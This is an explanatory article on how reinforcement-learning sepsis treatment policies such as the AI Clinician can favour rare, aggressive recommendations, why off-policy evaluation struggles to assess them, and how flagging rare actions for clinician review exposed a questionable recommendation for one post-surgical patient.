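# Flagging rare and aggressive recommendations in learned treatment policies for clinician review

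## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records and why it can favour rare actions

A treatment policy is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every state a patient might be in. Researchers compute such policies from the records of past patients, mostly with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions with delayed consequences. They have done this for sepsis, HIV, schizophrenia and weaning patients off mechanical ventilators. For each state, the learned policy gives the treatment that seems best in the records, judged by a chosen outcome such as survival after 90 days.

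Trying an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so researchers usually evaluate it on the same kind of records it was learned from. These records make it hard to judge a treatment that clinicians almost never gave to similar patients, or a dose well above their usual one. Such a recommendation could be a real improvement that doctors have missed, or it could come from a few patients who happened to do well. One response is to flag these recommendations by a stated rule and have a clinician inspect the patient cases behind them before anyone deploys the policy. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy. The design of that policy also shows where odd recommendations come from.

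### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Intensive-care treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The best dose and timing of each remain uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn them from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public database MIMIC-III. They then tested the learned strategy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

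The researchers first divided each stay into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group is a state. Each stay's sequence of states ends in one of two extra states, death or survival. An action is the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses the patient received during a step. The researchers divided fluids into five levels (none, then four quartiles of the doses clinicians gave) and did the same for vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions for one stay, together with its outcome.

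The researchers then estimated transition probabilities by counting, for each state and action, how often patients moved to each other state. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Two patients in the same cluster therefore have the same predicted future, even if one has been getting worse all day and the other has just started to recover.

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. From the transitions T and the reward R one can compute the value of taking action a in state s:

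Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s′) + γ V(s′))

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a discount factor, here 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm starts with a random policy, computes these values, switches every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The result is a table with one recommended action for each of the 750 states.

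The researchers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among actions that clinicians had taken with some frequency. Even so, patients in the test hospitals would have received vasopressors 30% of the time under the policy's recommendations, compared with 17% in practice.

### Why the highest estimate is often a badly measured one

Every Q in that table is estimated from a finite number of patients, sometimes very few. Suppose that in some state all treatments are equally good and 80% of patients survive whatever they receive. Ignoring the discount, each action then has a true value of 60. If clinicians took one action 160 times, its estimate will be close to 60, with a standard error of about 6. If they took another action only five times, the standard error is about 36, and the chance that all five patients survived, giving an estimate of 100,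 is one in three. If the state has ten such rare actions, the chance that at least one of them has an estimate of 100 is 98%. The algorithm will select that action, although it is no better than the rest.

It can also be worse. If only 60% of patients survive under each of the ten rare actions, which doubles the death rate, the chance that at least one of them shows five survivors out of five is still about 55%.

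The general result needs no particular numbers. Write Q̂ for an estimate and E for its average over many imaginary repetitions of the data collection. The largest estimate in a state is always at least as large as the estimate for any one action. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average for any one action, including the best one:

E(max Q̂) ≥ max E(Q̂)

If the individual estimates are right on average, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action, and the value that the algorithm reports for its choice is too high on average. The two sides are equal only when the same action has the highest estimate in every repetition. Underestimates do not cancel this bias. A rare action whose five patients all died has an estimate that is too low, but the algorithm does not choose that action, so the error never appears in a recommendation.

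Requiring at least five observations per cell removes the sparsest cells from the table but keeps those with only five, six or ten. Because each state's value is used to calculate the values of the states before it, an inflated estimate for one state also raises those for earlier states.

This argument applies to rare actions at any dose. In a state where most patients are fairly stable, though, clinicians usually give a little fluid and no vasopressor, so nearly every other cell in the five-by-five grid is a more intensive treatment. A rare action that looks good by luck will then usually be an aggressive one. Ji and colleagues suspected that small samples of this kind explained some of the high vasopressor doses they found.

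There is some evidence that the chosen actions can be unstable. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned sepsis policies from MIMIC-III with 100 clusters instead of 750. When they repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. Sampling error doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the clusters also changed between runs, but a doctor can learn little about sepsis from a recommendation that depends on a random seed.

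The same group also checked whether a model's estimate of its policy's value was achievable. In their cohort, where 21% of patients died, clinicians' treatment had a value of about 30 on the ±100 scale after discounting. A value of 50 would mean that no patient died. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require zero deaths and much shorter stays. Maximising over noisy estimates produces overestimates like this, though a badly specified model could also have contributed.

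The problem can also arise without clustered states. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* that any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of records can overestimate the value of actions outside recorded practice and then favour them, which is why many later methods keep the policy close to what clinicians did.

### Confounding is a different error

More data would fix the problem of small samples that look good by chance, but not confounding, which arises when a factor missing from the state affects both the treatment and the outcome.

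Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same state, but half are sicker than the rest in a way that the recorded variables miss. Clinicians treat 400 of the 500 sicker patients and 100 of the 500 others. The treatment cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the sicker group and from 5% to 4% in the other. Then 164 of the 500 treated patients die, compared with 70 of the 500 untreated patients, so a useful treatment appears to more than double mortality. It would appear just as harmful with a million patients in the same proportions.

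In sepsis, this tends to push a policy towards too little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ-failure scores, which makes little clinical sense. Most such patients in the records received aggressive treatment and many still died, while almost no comparable patients went without it. Confounding made aggressive treatment look bad, and with so few comparable cases, the policies could overestimate the benefit of minimal treatment. The two errors can therefore reinforce each other, and a rare recommendation may be for too little treatment rather than too much.

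Some confounders are hard to spot in a patient's record. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of stopping vasopressors. Doctors stop them when a patient recovers, but also when they and the family decide on comfort care for a dying patient. Intensive-care data often have no label to distinguish the two cases.

Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded window, and died within 24 hours of that point. The rule is sensible, but it infers a move to comfort care from the timing of vasopressor use and death, so it will miss cases that followed another pattern.

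A policy can also make aggressive recommendations because it has too few treatments to choose from. When Gottesman's group let a policy control only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had identified patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the possible actions.

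### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The AI Clinician's developers used a common form of it, weighted importance sampling, which averages patients' outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the learned policy would have recommended.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the learned policy gives action a in state s, and b(a | s) the probability under the behaviour policy, the estimated pattern of what clinicians actually did. The weight of patient i is a product over all the time steps of the stay:

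wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward, the estimated value of the policy is

Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes observed in patients. Without that division, Gottesman and colleagues got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100.

A policy that always gives the same action in a given state has a π of either one or zero, so a single disagreement makes the patient's weight zero. To soften this, the AI Clinician's developers scored a version that gives the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the last 1% over the other 24. If clinicians chose the recommended action 40% of the time in some state, a patient who received it has their weight multiplied by about 2.5, while a patient who received another action that clinicians chose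 equally often has theirs multiplied by about 0.001. If clinicians chose the recommended action only 1% of the time, a patient who received it has their weight multiplied by 99, and two such matches in one stay multiply it by nearly 10,000.

A cohort of thousands can therefore shrink to a few people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all weights are equal, and is close to one when one patient has nearly all the weight. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with any weight at all. They found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted towards the score of their learned policy. Even for a policy that always took clinicians' most common action, the number was 167. The 25 patients stayed for 3.7 time steps on average, against 13 in the whole data set, because a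 policy is much more likely to agree with clinicians at every step of a short stay.

The score is therefore least informative about the recommendations that most need checking. Suppose a policy copies clinicians in every state but one, where it recommends a dose nobody ever gave. Every patient who passed through that state loses all or nearly all of their weight. The score then averages over patients who never reached the state, and it would be the same whether the dose cures people or kills them. If a few clinicians did give the dose, the score depends on those few patients and on the estimate of b for a rare choice. Luo and colleagues found that the errors of their behaviour model tended to be largest at these small probabilities.

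### The zero-drug dispute

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of the model from different samples of the Boston data and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. In the test hospitals, it had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for clinicians. For comparison, they also scored a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the zero-drug policy scored above the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. Leaving septic patients untreated should not beat treating them, so they suspected a fault in the model or the scoring. They attributed the result to importance sampling skipping the hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the clinicians' score but barely affects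 the score of a policy that would have acted differently.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug score was an artefact. When scoring this policy, the estimator discards patients who received any drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and a policy that benefited from the bias towards untreated patients would have recommended no treatment.

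The first half of the reply is right, and Gottesman's group had described the same mechanism a year earlier. The second half makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician's score came from untreated patients in particular. But the argument also requires that the patients whose care matched the policy were representative, which the reply does not show. The short stays that Gottesman's group found for a similar policy give reason to doubt it. The reply also concedes the central point, that one can infer little about which policy was better where the two differ.

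The critique by Jeter and colleagues also had weaknesses. Their reconstruction used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, with 1-hour steps and a mortality of 40%, so it was a different policy for a sicker population. Their most striking example, a patient left without recommended treatment through hours of low blood pressure, was a single case from that reconstruction. The AI Clinician's algorithm computed each policy from the transition model, and the developers used importance sampling weights only to score the 500 candidates and pick one, so the policy did not learn to exploit importance sampling during training, as the critique implied. Picking a policy by its score does still favour those whose scores are too high, and a test in other hospitals cannot remove a bias that both sets of records share.

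The 2018 paper's second argument was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. All three graphs showed a U-shaped curve that was lowest where the actual and recommended doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny on the scale of the graph, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose mostly meant that the patient was very sick.

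### How things stand in 2026

The difficulty remained after the dispute ended. When Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the MIMIC-III sepsis data, some deliberately naive policies scored better than the clinicians. With a reward based on an early-warning score, weighted importance sampling gave random treatment a score of −3.84 and clinicians −4.39 (higher is better).

Newer policies have the same problem. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used a language model to propose treatments and tested the resulting policy on 500 patients. Its effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even after a cap on the ratio at each time step altered 47% of the ratios. A random policy had an effective sample size of 1.0. Importance sampling therefore provides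 almost no information about how good the language-model policy is. Lee et al. also used an estimator that does not rely on these weights, so the low effective sample size does not settle the policy's quality.

A large cohort can still yield a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of anti-clotting drugs in stroke patients, used 44,894 patients for its evaluation, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21%, compared with the 10% it cites as a common minimum. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Two alternative estimates of the policy's value also differed by more than the study's tolerance, but the gap closed when the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. This adjustment did not address the shortage of comparable patients, which is a separate problem.

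Researchers still use weighted importance sampling to compare a model's recommendations with clinicians' treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and uses 10,000 bootstrap samples for the confidence interval. Bootstrapping shows how much the estimate changes when the same patients appear in different proportions, but it adds no information about treatments that none of them received.

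In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) asks researchers to report the effective sample size alongside several estimators, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines, and warns that estimators can agree because they share the same assumptions. A hospital could use those figures to judge how far to trust a policy's overall score. But to find the recommendations that rest on five or six patients, someone has to compare the policy's choice with what clinicians did in each state.

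## Finding states where the policy recommends rare and aggressive treatment

In a 2019 reply to critics, the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, wrote that the system "does not suggest rare decisions that were nearly never taken in real life". As evidence, they calculated how often clinicians had taken the recommended action in each of the 750 states. The share was above 5% in 513 states (68%).

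In the remaining 237 states, clinicians took the recommended action 5% of the time or less. Even 5% is a low threshold, since a clinician choosing at random among the 25 actions would take each one 4% of the time. The count also weights every state equally, whether patients passed through it fifty times or a thousand. The reply describes the result as holding "over 2/3 of the time", but two-thirds of the states may not contain two-thirds of the decisions.

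### The selection rule

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the policy from the developers' published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, and searched it for the rarest recommendations. Let n(s) be the number of times patients were in state s in the training data, and n(s, a\*) the number of those times that clinicians took the recommended action a\*. The share is

b(a\* | s) = n(s, a\*) / n(s)

They kept the states where this share was at most 1%, which left 15. For the ten rarest, they plotted the recommended doses of both drugs next to the combination clinicians most often gave in the same state. From the plot they chose a state where the recommendation was much more intensive than usual care. A computer can apply the 1% cut-off, but choosing the state from the plot took judgement, and the paper sets no minimum gap between the doses.

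Patients in the chosen state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a mildly raised white blood cell count. The state occurs 632 times in the training data. Clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor (161 times). Ji and colleagues took this to be a slow drip that keeps an intravenous line open. The policy recommends 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Clinicians chose that combination 6 times (0.95%).

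Neither dose is extreme by intensive-care standards. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) sorts doses into levels with clinically chosen boundaries, and both doses would fall into the second of its four non-zero levels. The recommendation is aggressive because the patients are stable, so a rule that checks only for hazardous doses could miss it.

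A clinician can't review a cluster, so a flagged state has to be traced to a patient. Ji and colleagues chose a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery who had passed through the state and received the common action, and they started their simulations at that point in her stay. The reviewer can then compare the recommendation with what actually happened to her under usual care. The records of the six patients who did receive the larger doses would instead show why anyone gave that treatment to a patient who looked stable on the recorded variables, but the paper doesn't examine them.

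### Six survivors out of six

All six of those patients survived. Of the 161 who received the common action, 148 (92%) survived. The rare action looks better on these figures, and Ji and colleagues say this is why the model recommended it.

Six patients are too few to support that preference. If both actions had the same survival rate of 92%, the chance of six survivors out of six would be

(148/161)⁶ ≈ 0.60

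So an action no better than usual care would produce a perfect record most of the time. If the rare action were worse, with a true survival rate of 80%, six out of six would still survive 26% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the six outcomes rule out only survival rates below about 61%. For the common action, the range of uncertainty is about 87% to 95%.

If one of the six patients given the rare action had died, its survival rate would have dropped to 83%, below that of usual care, whereas one more death among the 161 patients given usual care would have lowered their rate by less than one percentage point. Because the algorithm picks the best of several actions, it is even more likely to choose one whose patients did well by chance.

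This arithmetic is simplified because it treats survival as the direct result of a single four-hour decision. The algorithm instead averages the estimated values of the states the six patients moved to next. Those values also depend on other patients' records, so the real calculation is not simply 100% against 92%. But six patients can reach at most six different next states, and each of their transitions has a sixth of the total weight, compared with less than 1% for each transition after the common action.

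There may be less evidence than the counts suggest. Ji and colleagues describe the 161 both as occasions and as patients. A stable patient can easily remain in the same cluster for several steps, and if some patients are counted more than once, there are fewer than 161 independent outcomes. The same applies to the six. The records contain almost no information about the larger doses in this state, and even that could be confounded, since clinicians presumably had some reason for treating these six differently. This does not show that the larger doses would harm anyone.

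### The hundred rarest recommendations

A single state could be a fluke, so Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where the recommended action made up the smallest share of clinicians' actions. On average, clinicians took the recommended action 6.4 times per state (1.5% of the time) and their most common action 154.5 times (35.7%).

These 100 states are 13% of the 750 but contain 26.2% of the transitions in the training data. Since the policy gives one action per state, it would have recommended one of these rarely chosen treatments at about a quarter of the recorded decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system avoids rare decisions. However, the two analyses used separately fitted versions of the model and slightly different cohorts, so their figures don't combine exactly.

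The rare recommendations also tend to be more aggressive than usual care. In 99 of the 100 states, the most common action included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them. In 49 of those 87, the dose was in the upper half of non-zero doses in the data. In the other 12 of the 99, neither the policy nor usual care included a vasopressor, so the two can differ only in the amount of fluid.

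The average counts are consistent with Ji and colleagues' suspicion that small samples explain some of the high vasopressor doses. A direct test would be to recompute the policy requiring, say, 50 observations instead of five and see whether the vasopressor recommendations disappear, but the paper doesn't report one. As the first section explained, almost every alternative to a little fluid and no vasopressor is more intensive. This explains why the policy errs toward more intensive treatment, but not how often it does so.

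The analysis excludes states in which clinicians took each action fewer than five times. In these states, the software defaults to recommending no treatment. That recommendation isn't learned from the data, but a patient in such a state would still receive it, so a review should list these states separately.

### A low share and a low count are different problems

The AI Clinician's floor of five observations for each action in a state interacts with the 1% rule in a way that is easy to overlook. If the recommended action has at least five observations, its share can be 1% or less only when

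n(s) ≥ 5 / 0.01 = 500

No state with fewer than 500 visits can be flagged, however weak the evidence for its recommendation. The same effect probably helps explain why the hundred rarest recommendations came from states with so many visits. Dividing the average counts by the average shares gives roughly 430 visits per state, about twice the data set's average.

It also affects the count of 513. In a state with fewer than 100 visits, five observations are more than 5%. Every small state whose recommended action met the five-observation floor therefore counts as one where the policy follows fairly common practice, even if the recommendation depends on five patients. Neither paper reports how many of the 513 are such states.

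The table compares the state that Ji and colleagues inspected with two invented ones. The limit of 30 observations is arbitrary. When survival is near 92%, 30 observations give a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

| State | Visits | Times clinicians took the recommended action | Share | Share of 1% or less | Fewer than 30 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected by Ji and colleagues | 632 | 6 | 0.95% | Yes | Yes |
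| Small state (invented) | 60 | 5 | 8.3% | No | Yes |
| Large state (invented) | 5,000 | 45 | 0.9% | Yes | No |

In the small state, the recommendation isn't unusual, since about one clinician in twelve would have made the same choice, but the estimate behind it has a standard error of 12 points and is too imprecise to be of much use. In the large state, the estimate is reasonably precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, but clinicians avoided the treatment more than 99% of the time. They may have been wrong to avoid it, or the 45 patients who received it may have differed from the rest in some way that the records don't show. A statistician can deal with the small state by collecting more data or removing the action, but assessing the recommendation in the large state requires someone who knows why doctors avoid the treatment. To catch both kinds of state, a flag has to use both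 thresholds and trigger when either one is crossed.

Whether a state falls below the 1% cut-off can depend on a single clinician action. In the inspected state, clinicians took the recommended action six times. If they had taken it seven times, its share would have been 1.1% and the state would not have been listed. Ranking the states and starting with those where the recommended action is rarest, as in the analysis of the hundred rarest, avoids reading too much into the cut-off.

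### Rarity depends on how patients are grouped

Whether a treatment counts as rare depends on how the clustering algorithm groups patients. Suppose clinicians gave a vasopressor in 5 of 500 visits by stable patients and in 40 of 100 visits by patients whose blood pressure was falling. If the two groups are separate states, the shares are 1% and 40%. If the algorithm puts them in one state, the share is 45 of 600, or 7.5%. A recommendation of vasopressors for that state would not be flagged as rare at either the 1% or the 5% threshold, even though five-sixths of the visits were by stable patients, who almost never received one.

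Splitting a cluster can also hide an action. If clinicians took an action eight times in a large state and the algorithm divides that state in half, each half may contain only four of those uses. The floor of five then removes the action from both. Gottesman and colleagues found that re-clustering the same patients changed about three-quarters of the recommended treatments, so the list of flagged states will probably change substantially between runs too. It would help to repeat the clustering several times and prioritize patients whom the rule flags in most runs.

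Many newer policies have no clusters in which to count clinicians' actions. Sun and Tang instead estimate clinicians' behaviour from a patient's nearest neighbours, the recorded steps that most resemble the present one. They tried neighbourhoods from 21 steps up to 5√n, where n is the number of steps in the data, and the largest size predicted clinicians' actions best. With 21 neighbours, any action that appears has a share of at least 4.8%, so a 1% rule could only pick out actions that never appear. With 100,000 recorded steps, the largest neighbourhood has about 1,580, and a 1% share is roughly 16 observations.

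When every patient has the same number of neighbours, a share threshold is also a count threshold, but this only partly solves the problem of small states. A patient with an unusual condition also gets 1,580 neighbours, many of whom may be only loosely similar, and the share does not account for how far away they are.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains two estimates of each treatment's value on the same data from different starting points. The gap between the estimates tends to widen where data are thin, so the method prefers treatments whose gap is below a limit. That limit is the 75th percentile of the gap for treatments that clinicians actually gave, so using it as a flag would also pick out about a quarter of the clinicians' own decisions. The paper describes the gap as a heuristic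 for ranking treatments, not a probability that a treatment is safe. The gap can be small even when both estimates are wrong, for example because both learned from the same few patients who happened to do well.

Sun and Tang trained policies with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 stays and concluded that step length can substantially shape the learned policy. Step length can also change how aggressive a given treatment appears. In their four-hour grid, 848 cc of fluid is in the second non-zero level. If a nurse gave all of it in the first hour, the one-hour grid would record one step at the highest level and three steps with no fluid. For vasopressors, each grid uses the highest dose during the step, so a brief infusion counts for four hours in the four-hour grid and one hour in the one-hour grid.

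### When one treatment is more aggressive than another

When only one drug is given, a more aggressive treatment is a higher dose. With two drugs, the natural definition is that one treatment is more aggressive than another if neither of its doses is lower and at least one is higher. The recommendation in the inspected state is more aggressive than usual care because it gives more fluid and more vasopressor. This definition is a partial order, so it doesn't rank two treatments when one has more vasopressor but less fluid than the other.

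The number of treatments that can't be compared with usual care depends on what usual care is. If it is the lowest non-zero level of fluid and no vasopressor, 19 of the other 24 treatments in the grid are more intensive, one is less intensive (no treatment at all), and four can't be compared. If it is the middle level of both drugs, eight are more intensive, eight are less intensive, and eight can't be compared. The definition therefore works well for stable patients but much less well for patients in shock.

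Treatments that can't be ranked matter for the AI Clinician because, according to Komorowski and colleagues, it gives more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians do on average. A flag that requires more of both drugs would miss that kind of change, and a flag based on the total amount of treatment would need a way to convert between millilitres of fluid and micrograms of vasopressor, which nobody has. It is simpler to test each drug separately and show the reviewer which one triggered the flag.

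A common shortcut is to measure the distance between two treatments on the grid. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, do this when they study whether patients fared better if their care resembled a policy's recommendations:

d = √((difference in fluid level)² + (difference in vasopressor level)²)

This is reasonable for their purpose but would make a poor flag, because it ignores direction. Starting a vasopressor two levels above usual care gives a distance of 2, and so does stopping one that is two levels up. Tan and colleagues also average the distance over the whole stay, which can hide a single large disagreement. The largest possible distance in a five-by-five grid is about 5.7, but if it occurs at one of 18 steps and the policy agrees with the clinicians at the other 17, the average is about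 0.3.

The comparison with the most common action also has a weakness. In the inspected state, clinicians chose that action only 25% of the time. They chose neither it nor the recommended action at 465 of the 632 visits, and the paper doesn't report what they did instead. Perhaps many of those patients received slightly less fluid or slightly more vasopressor than the policy recommended. The recommended cell would still be rare, because the grid divides a continuous range of doses into 25 cells, but the recommendation would be less unusual than it looks. One could check this by calculating the share of decisions in which both doses were at least as high as the recommended ones. If that share is also close to 1%, the treatment is outside normal practice for the state.

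### Why overall dose charts cannot replace the state-by-state check

Several recent papers compare a policy with clinicians in a heatmap, a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels in which darker cells stand for more frequent treatments. Let d(s) be the fraction of all decisions that fall in state s. The policy's value in the cell for treatment a is

Σ d(s) × π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all states. Very different policies can have the same sum. If half of all decisions concern patients in shock and half concern stable patients, and clinicians give vasopressors to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, the chart shows vasopressors at 50% of decisions. A policy that did the exact opposite would produce an identical chart.

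Even without such cancellation, a single state is too small to see. The averages in the analysis of the hundred rarest recommendations imply about 165,000 transitions in total. The inspected state's 632 visits are roughly 0.4% of these, so its recommendation adds 0.4 percentage points to one cell. Tan and colleagues print a number in a cell only if it is at least 4%.

Dividing patients by severity helps a little. Tan and colleagues split them into two groups at a score of 8 on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Their charts suggest that the policy recommends minimal treatment for the less sick group and moderate fluids, with selective use of vasopressors, for the sicker group. This is good evidence that the policy takes some account of severity. But each group contains thousands of patients in very different conditions, and the charts would not show a few hundred patients for whom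 the recommendation has almost no precedent.

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses three severity bands to compare clinicians with a policy trained partly on simulated patients. Clinicians mostly gave little fluid and little vasopressor, while the policy recommended moderate vasopressor doses more often. Xu and colleagues interpret this as more proactive treatment. But in their chart of dose difference against mortality, the policy never recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave to patients with the highest SOFA scores. If both charts describe the same decisions, all of the extra vasopressor was recommended for patients with low or middling scores, which is a reason for caution. The AI Clinician's hundred rarest recommendations show a similar pattern, with vasopressors recommended in states where clinicians usually gave none. The increase in *medDreamer* might still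 be justified, but judging that would require knowing how often clinicians gave those doses to comparable patients, which the paper does not report.

A heatmap can also show a worrying difference between a policy and clinicians without identifying the patients affected. Many of the policies that Sun and Tang tested had a higher estimated value than the clinicians, but their heatmaps differed substantially from the clinicians' heatmap, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit the policies' clinical use. Almost all of the policies still chose no vasopressor and little fluid most often, so the disagreement lies somewhere among the less common treatment combinations.

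Pei and colleagues replace severity scores with blood pressure and lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. They divide each into five ranges and calculate how likely their policy is to start a vasopressor in each of the 25 combinations. The probability is high where blood pressure is low and lactate is high, and low for stable patients. This comes closer to checking each state than a dose chart does, and it would probably reveal a tendency to give vasopressors to stable patients. But the 25 combinations cover only 1,500 decisions, an average of 60 each, and the results don't show how often clinicians started a vasopressor in the same combinations.

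They also report how often they had to clip the ratio between the policy's probability and the clinicians' at a single step. They clipped it at 91.8% of steps when the policy always took the treatment with the highest estimated value, and at 47–48% when it chose among eight proposals from a model that imitates clinicians. The ratio concerns the treatment that the clinician gave, so the 91.8% figure does not measure how often the policy recommended rare treatments. If a policy always gives one treatment per state, the ratio is zero whenever the clinician did something else, and it is clipped whether the policy preferred the second most common treatment or one that nobody had ever given.

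The same confusion of direction can affect measures that researchers do calculate state by state. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how probable the clinician's action was under the policy and treats a low value as a sign that the action was poor by the policy's standards. A flag for rare recommendations needs the reverse, which is how likely clinicians were to choose the policy's action. For example, a policy could assign a probability of 60% to the clinicians' usual treatment and 40% to one they never use.

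The paper's third measure of agreement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can do the job if one calculates it in the right direction. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy that always gives action a\*, the divergence of the policy from the clinicians' behaviour in a state is

−ln b(a\* | s)

This divergence is the share from the selection rule on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks states in the same order. It is 4.7 in the inspected state, but would be 1.4 if the policy recommended the most common action there. Researchers who already calculate this divergence could list the states with the highest values, and the number of observations for each, with almost no extra work. Averaging the divergence over all states would hide these states again.

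## What the review of one flagged patient revealed about the sepsis model

Ji and colleagues judged the flagged recommendation by comparing the model's predictions for the heart-surgery patient with her recorded vital signs and treatments, and with her doctors' notes.

### How the side-by-side review works

The predictions come from roll-outs, simulated stays that start in the patient's state at the flagged time step. At each step, the computer looks up the policy's action for the current state and draws the next state at random from the model's transition probabilities. The roll-out ends when the simulated patient survives or dies, or after 20 steps. Because the draws are random, roll-outs from the same starting state can differ. Ji and colleagues ran five for each patient.

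A clinician can't interpret a series of cluster numbers, so the researchers represented each simulated step by its cluster's median vital signs and plotted these over time with the doses. The same charts have one line for the patient's recorded measurements and another for the medians of the clusters she actually passed through. A large gap between those two lines means the clusters describe her poorly, so the simulation is unreliable from its first step.

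The researchers then read the patient's full clinical notes. Unlike the model's variables, the notes record why she came to hospital, what her doctors thought was wrong and why they changed her treatment.

### A patient who was already recovering

The woman had come to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath, after an earlier visit revealed coronary artery disease. Surgeons performed a bypass and sent her to intensive care the same day. About 8 hours into her stay there, her doctors started fluids and vasopressors. At around 12 hours, radiologists noted signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). By 20 hours, when the roll-outs begin, the doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments.

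Within the first day, the team took her off sedation and removed her breathing tube. They gave her beta blockers, which suggests they considered her circulation stable, because these drugs slow the heart and lower blood pressure. They also gave her diuretics to remove the extra fluid. She went home on the fifth day after surgery, in good condition and without oedema.

At the 20-hour mark, the policy recommended restarting both drugs at larger doses, including most of a litre of fluid over four hours. Her doctors were about to do the opposite. Ji and colleagues found no clear reason to support her blood pressure and judged that the treatment would probably have raised her risk of pulmonary oedema. The model had no information about the surgery, and diuretics are not among its 25 actions.

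Some of the patients whose data were used to learn the policy may not have had sepsis, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. The published extracts from the flagged patient's notes mention no infection. She was included because she met the cohort's criteria for sepsis, which are an antibiotic prescription, laboratory tests for infection and an organ-failure score of at least 2. But surgeons routinely give antibiotics to prevent infection, and being on vasopressors after an operation is enough to score at least 2.

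### Blood pressure that did not respond

Besides a treatment without a clinical reason, the review found two faults in the simulated stays. In most of the five roll-outs, the patient left intensive care while still on vasopressors, and in two of them she left within four hours of the first dose. Clinicians wean a patient off vasopressors and monitor her for a while before discharging her from intensive care.

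The other fault was in how the simulated blood pressure responded to vasopressors. These drugs act within about half an hour, and in the patient's real record her pressure rose in the step after a dose. In the roll-outs, it barely changed after the first recommended dose. In one roll-out, she received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute, about five times the initial recommendation, between 32 and 36 hours, but her pressure did not rise until 40 to 44 hours. Ji and colleagues suspected that the model does not represent the drug's effect accurately.

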